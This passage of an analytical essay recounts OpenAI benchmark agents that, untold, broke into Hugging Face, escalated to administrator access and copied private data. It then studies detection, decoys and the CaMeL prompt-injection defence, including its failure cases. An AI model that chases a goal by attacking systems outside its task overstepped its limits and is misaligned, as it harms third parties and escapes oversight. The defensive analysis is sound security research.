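| 12 | 3,892 | They gain administrator access and copy private data |
| 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts them off |

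The agents got in by uploading datasets that made Hugging Face's processing machines reveal secrets and then run commands. According to OpenAI's report, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator access in several clusters (groups of linked machines). They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays the company's finding that the agents opened some records of search queries and only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a similar one.

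AI helped discover the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signals from everyday noise. Several of these signals together revealed the attack. But the agents had been in the production systems for about two and a half days when Hugging Face cut them off, and they had needed only 13 hours to gain administrator access.

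Part of the delay may have been because 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the detector may have detected a problem before anyone was ready to act on it.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced passwords and keys. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure.

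AI also helped with the investigation. Language-model agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, identified which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but doesn't conclude that commercial models should have no such filters.

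### The alert that people overruled

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected one of them scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They disconnected the server, added restrictions and resumed security tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

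OpenAI did not suspect its own models even after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. A new internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its models to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert in June, but the people who checked it misjudged how serious it was. An agent attacking software can look normal during a hacking test, so the context that human reviewers are supposed to add made the alert easier to dismiss. OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the July behaviour as unsafe. If so, the defence failed because it was switched off, although it is easier to claim afterwards that a detector would have caught something.

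### How many actions failed

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports a total of 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters of related actions. The company states that most of these actions achieved nothing, but it has not published a count of the failures, and the security firm Anzenna warns against calculating one from the total. The agents carried out 4,914 of the actions before they reached Hugging Face, so its controls could not have stopped them. Many of the other 12,699 may have been parts of a single attempt.

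Most of the individual techniques were familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls them mundane and says the novelty is that an agent combined them without supervision. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for these kinds of behaviour. That is plausible, but Elastic wrote this after the timeline appeared, and a rule that matches an attack is useful only if it doesn't also match thousands of harmless events.

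Hugging Face considers volume the main change for defenders, because the successful steps were mixed in with so many failed ones. But failed steps also leave evidence. If each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an alert, a careful person who needed 50 actions would have a 5% chance of causing any, while 12,699 actions would cause about 13 alerts.

Those 13 alerts help only if someone can pick them out. If the company also gets 1,000 false alerts a day across 1,000 machines, each machine averages two or three over two and a half days, so 13 real alerts on one machine would stand out. But if the attack is spread over 41 machines, most of them have no real alert, and a defender who checks one machine at a time sees nothing unusual. The defender has to link the alerts in another way, for instance by noticing that the same stolen key was used on several machines. Hugging Face's detection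 connected signals like this, but too late to keep the agents from gaining control.

### Who had the idea?

Humans devised the whole strategy for the Drift intrusion, and it worked without AI. This fits the part of Fortuna's fourth premise in which a human supplies the idea. The strategy took months of personal contact with a few people, so the intrusion is not evidence that AI would have helped scale the idea up.

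The fourth premise does not describe the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the attackers' AI did more than scale up a human plan. OpenAI's staff chose the test, trained the models and gave them tools, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents chose the target, found exposed credentials and discovered flaws in the company's systems. They also exploited flaws in other software that its developer had not known about.

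The premise could be defended as a claim about what attackers need, since most criminals may be able to manage with old ideas. But that makes it less useful for predicting attacks, because a criminal who could rent agents like these would no longer need a plan.

The agents also often coped badly with a network they had never seen. Mexico Business News cites an analysis that found them repeating finished tasks and producing many incoherent commands. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that the strongest models solved only about 10% to 20% of the tasks in ExploitGym and a similar test. Both attackers and defenders need AI that generalises, but an attacker can succeed with a system that does so poorly, provided that it can keep trying and most failures do not harm the attack. A defender whose system is wrong as often will miss intrusions or shut out customers.

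### What a failed attempt costs

An attempt is worth making if its expected gain is larger than its expected cost. For attempts that rarely succeed, this is roughly

p × V > k + q × L,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, k is the direct cost of trying, q is the chance that a failure exposes the attacker and L is what the exposure costs.

If an operation like the one at Drift cost $3 million in wages, travel and false identities, one $280 million success would pay for 93 attempts. But at six months each, those attempts would take one team more than 46 years. Time and the supply of skilled people are the main limits on human attackers of this kind. Exposure is also a serious setback, because they lose identities that took months to build and other exchanges learn what to look for.

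Automated attempts can run in parallel, and a failed command may use only a little computing power. In the next table, which uses invented figures, each attempt by an agent costs $0.10 and gaining access is worth $100,000.

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Cost of exposure | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | $50 | about 1 in 170,000 |
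| 1% | $5,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 | about 1 in 200 |

Without detection, even a nearly hopeless attempt is worthwhile. Detection deters attackers much more when they also lose something hard to replace. A blocked agent loses little if it can open another account and continue, but it may have to start again if the defender replaces every key it has seen and rebuilds the machines it has used.

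After an incomplete clean-up, attackers can regain access with little effort. On 19 July, agents based on another of OpenAI's models found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems. They used it to regain administrator access without repeating most of the earlier work.

The agents also saved one another effort by sharing tools and stolen credentials. OpenAI's report describes a message board that the agents improvised on one of the company's internal servers. Once one agent found a method that worked, others could copy it without repeating the failed attempts that led to it.

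The threat of exposure deters only attackers who take it into account. Fear of arrest may hold a criminal back, but an agent pursuing a test score may ignore the trouble it causes its developer. The law could hold the company that runs the agent responsible. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. One of his readers replies that intent would be hard to prove, because OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

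### Leading an AI attacker astray

Deception makes failure riskier for attackers because a wrong step is more likely to expose them. A defender can leave a fake password or access key where an intruder is likely to find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single use strongly suggests an intrusion, even if the detector cannot recognise the intruder's methods.

On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and passed them on to the other agents. If one had been a decoy, the check could have raised an alarm the day before the agents entered the production systems. But outsiders probably test keys leaked on public sites all the time, so that alarm might not have seemed urgent. An alarm from a decoy key inside a production machine would be rarer and more informative. The agents collected many keys from such machines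 over the next three days and tried them on other systems.

Decoys work better against agents that share information. If each agent has a 10% chance of trying a particular fake key, the chance that at least one of 20 independent agents tries it is 88%. Agents that read the same false note may also waste time on the same dead end. But agents can share warnings too, so the first one to recognise a decoy can protect the rest.

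A decoy only works on an attacker who goes near it. In Lee and colleagues' simulated networks, defenders that kept placing decoys did worse against attackers that chose their targets differently. How long the deception lasts depends on whether the attacker can check what it has found. A fake file of test solutions would probably have attracted OpenAI's agents, but they could have submitted an answer from it and learned from the score that it was wrong. An intruder who steals a fake customer list may not find out for weeks that it is fake.

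Defenders can also plant text to mislead an AI attacker. An agent inside a network has to read files, error messages and command output, all of which the defender can write. Planted text could tell the agent that its task is complete or send it to an isolated machine. This is prompt injection with the roles reversed, and the failure of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested suggests that language models are hard to protect against it. The attacker's model would then face inputs that are unlike its training data and chosen by an opponent.

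The defender would be in a weaker position than Nasr and colleagues, who could query their target hundreds of times. A company can practise on models it has access to, but in Jain and colleagues' experiment, attacks that worked on one model worked on a different one only 12% of the time. If planted texts carried over to the attacker's model at that rate and independently of one another, ten of them would have a 72% chance of misleading the attacker at least once. Knowing which model to prepare for would improve the odds, but Hugging Face did not learn whose agents it had been fighting until a week after it shut them out.

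## CaMeL: a defence that does not have to recognise the attack

Filters and extra training failed against adaptive prompt injections because they had to recognise each attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, which restricts what can happen after hostile text misleads the model that reads it. The design accepts that this will sometimes happen. It is therefore much less vulnerable to an opponent who chooses the tasks and can always make new ones (Fortuna's second and third premises).

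### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits an assistant into two models. The planner can use tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. It can answer a question such as "What is Bob's address?", and the system stores the answer without showing it to the planner.

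This split keeps hostile instructions from reaching the planner, but hostile text can still corrupt an answer. If the quarantined model takes a false address for Bob from an email, a correctly planned message goes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore has the planner write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and adds an interpreter that runs the program and tags every value in it. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before a tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the action.

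### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose an employee tells the assistant: "Send Bob the file he asks for in his last email." The planner, which has not seen the email, writes a program with five steps:

1. Fetch Bob's last email.
2. Ask the quarantined model which file the email requests.
3. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address.
4. Fetch the file.
5. Send the file to the address.

Bob's email quotes a message in which an outsider has hidden an instruction to send the file to a stranger. The instruction can't add a sixth step, because the planner finished the program before step 1 fetched the email. But it can cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address at step 3. Step 4 then fetches the file, along with a tag listing the people allowed to read it. Before step 5, the policy checks whether the address is on that list. It isn't, so the interpreter does not send the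 file.

Rewording the email makes no difference because the policy does not check its text. If the attacker writes 10,000 versions and they all deceive the quarantined model, step 5 still fails every time. A filter that stopped 99% of the same messages would let about 100 through.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee exactly. It has two parts:

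- Only trusted information, such as the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, determines the program that the assistant follows. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a branch.
- The policy applies to every use of a tool.

CaMeL's guarantee requires that the user's request is honest, the planner never reads untrusted text, the interpreter tags values correctly, and the policy forbids harmful actions. It does not depend on how well the quarantined model resists deception.

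Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its interpreter meets the definition. They designed a small programming language for assistants and proved, with software that checks each step, that the language's interpreter tracks secret and untrusted values correctly.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a simpler defence. By the time the assistant first reads untrusted text, a monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that a hidden instruction could use. Dongol proves that the attacker then learns no more than they could have learned from an assistant that followed the same plan but ignored hidden instructions. The proof holds however the hidden instructions are worded, but it assumes that each one causes a single action, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker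 sees the assistant's messages but not exactly when each step happens.

This standard permits disclosures that are part of the task. If Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the standard allows a hidden instruction to obtain the calendar, which anyone could get by asking for a meeting, but not her password-reset code. A monitor that refuses every action also meets the standard, so researchers have to measure the assistant's usefulness separately.

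### Fewer completed tasks

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues broke seven defences, also measures how many harmless tasks an assistant completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results with its own for an undefended assistant, both using the model GPT-4o. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. The table compares how many harmless tasks the assistants completed in this test and two later ones, from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, and from Garby and colleagues.

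| Test | Compared with | Tasks solved by the comparison system | Tasks solved with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, all AgentDojo tasks | No defence | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| *SecureClaw*, all AgentDojo tasks | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 37.5% |

All three comparisons come from researchers presenting their own defences. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test, and the banking figures rest on only 16 tasks, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. But each comparison shows a large loss. With attacks present, the loss disappeared in the first comparison, where the undefended assistant solved 50.0% of its tasks and CaMeL 54.5%. It remained in the other two. SecureClaw solved 56.6% of its tasks under attack and CaMeL 31.0%, and in the banking runs that finished, CaMeL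 solved 71.1% without policies and 30% with them. A company whose assistant is rarely attacked would notice this loss much more than the benefit.

CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task.

Many tasks fail because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If an email refers to an unexpected attachment, an ordinary assistant opens it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already has a branch for it. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write prompt injections, accepts that its attack cannot change what an assistant does when the plan is fixed, but argues that such designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes assistants useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing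 LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who deliberately accept this trade-off in designs that prevent assistants from solving arbitrary tasks.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks a model solves, but the drop is smaller with better planners. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, and adding them would probably have lowered the scores further.

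It is harder to plan for an assistant that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had to plan for cookie banners, failed clicks and windows that might already be open. Their programs used a tool about 41 times on average, compared with five on AgentDojo. The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt each, the isolated assistant solved 28% of the 109 tasks the claim is based on.

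### Harm that the policies allow

A policy stops only the kinds of harm its author thought to forbid, so new ideas can still help an attacker. But the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit, and rewording an old trick won't produce one. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls the design the first credible defence of its kind but worries about asking users to write policies, a task he finds hard even after two decades in application security.

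CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before the assistant finishes. No single action breaks that rule, so their method checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. The method sometimes rejects a safe program because it has to simplify loops.

The policies matter less for attacks that need a tool the plan never uses. Garby and colleagues estimate that 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations in the banking tests involved such attacks, and the split between planner and quarantined model generally stopped them. In the other 47, the plan already included the kind of action the attacker wanted. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but many runs did not finish.

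False content can still do damage through permitted actions. In the example, the hidden text could change the answer at step 2, so that Bob receives a different file that he is allowed to read. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to read a document and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the document with a false bill, the assistant follows the user's request and pays the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop this kind of attack. The only two successes in 1,296 attacks on Garby and colleagues' own assistant were also of this kind. That assistant solved 75% of the harmless banking tasks, because its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance.

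Deceptive content on the screen can also make a program take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Their program had a branch for dismissing such notices, so the assistant clicked the advertisement and opened a site the attacker had chosen. Checks by additional models did not reliably stop this, because those models still had to recognise the deception.

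The planner can even write a program that removes the protection. One task required the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents could then determine which tools ran. Attacks on this task succeeded twice with the policies switched off.

### Users who approve everything

When an address is unfamiliar, CaMeL can ask the user for permission instead of refusing. This lets some useful tasks go ahead, but people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

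Even a careful user needs to know what an approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the system records only that the assistant may send one message. A hidden instruction then makes the assistant send her private data before the reply goes out. Sending the data uses up the approval, so the system blocks the reply she had read. If the approval covers only the exact text and recipient of the reply, the assistant can't use it to send the private data.

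### Mistakes in the interpreter

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lost some of the tags its policies depend on. When a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter could then treat the value as trusted. In the email example, an address that lost its tag this way might pass a policy that accepts only trusted recipients.

The interpreter can also mislabel data because of a step that didn't run. Suppose a program starts with a note that a customer is rich and deletes the note if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the deletion never runs, and the interpreter may fail to mark the note as derived from the balance. The note then reveals that the secret balance is high, but is tagged as public. The attacker can't insert such code, because the planner writes the program without seeing the attacker's text, but the planner might write it by accident.

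The original system also reran a program after an error, and the loop that restarted it was outside the part that tracks tags. An attacker who can see whether a policy blocked an attempt can learn one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough repetitions could reveal all of it. Developers can fix these ordinary software flaws, but each one breaks the guarantee until it is fixed.

The guarantee can also fail when several assistants work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one assistant fetched job applications from a database, another summarised them, and a third received the request "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The summary still contained an instruction that had been hidden in the database. The third assistant's planner treated the entire message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an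 outsider.

Their remedy sends untrusted values separately from the request, so the receiving planner never sees them. On a multi-assistant version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and 0.0% with the remedy. The set of attacks was fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the 0.0% result mainly confirms that the remedy works as designed. The reason to expect it to stop other attacks is that, by design, untrusted text should have no route to the planner.

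### Guarantees in cryptography and programming languages

Other parts of computer security have relied on guarantees of this kind for decades. In the earlier example, a program stored user names in a 64-byte block, and a longer name overwrote the memory next to the block. A memory-safe language such as Java checks every write and stops the program if the write would go outside the block. The check compares two numbers, so it works even for names no attacker has thought of yet. It doesn't stop the program from showing one customer another's records, and it can fail if the language's own software has a flaw or the program calls code written in an unsafe language.

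Encryption protects a message from anyone without the key, including people with methods nobody has seen, as long as no method is much faster than guessing the key. Mathematicians have not proved this assumption for the ciphers in common use. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so someone who tried a trillion per second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Encryption also doesn't help if someone steals the key or persuades its owner to use it, as in the attack on Drift, where the signatures that gave the attackers their powers were genuine.

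In each case, the designers found a condition that a machine can check or a mathematician can analyse without knowing what the attacker intends. CaMeL applies the same idea to assistants, but its condition is less complete because somebody has to decide who may read each file. Checking whether a write falls inside the block requires no such decision.

### Why malware and fraud are harder

Whether a program is malware often depends on who runs it and why. A program may encrypt every file on a computer to protect a backup or to demand a ransom. Support staff and intruders use the same software to control machines remotely. A rule that forbids these actions to keep attackers out also blocks the legitimate uses.

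No detector can tell from the code of every possible program whether the program will ever perform a specified forbidden action. Computer scientists proved this long before anyone used machine learning to detect malware. A sandbox avoids the problem by blocking the action when the program attempts it. If its sandbox has no flaws, a company can therefore guarantee that an unknown program won't read the customer database, but not that a program that needs the database won't misuse it.

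Fraud often involves no forbidden action. When a customer sends their savings to someone who has deceived them, the bank sees the right person, the right password and a payment the customer is entitled to make. Its records don't show whether the recipient's story is true. The bank can still limit the loss. A cap of £500 a day on payments to new recipients guarantees that a thief's new account receives no more than £500 from each customer on the first day, whatever the story, but it also delays an honest customer paying a deposit on a house.
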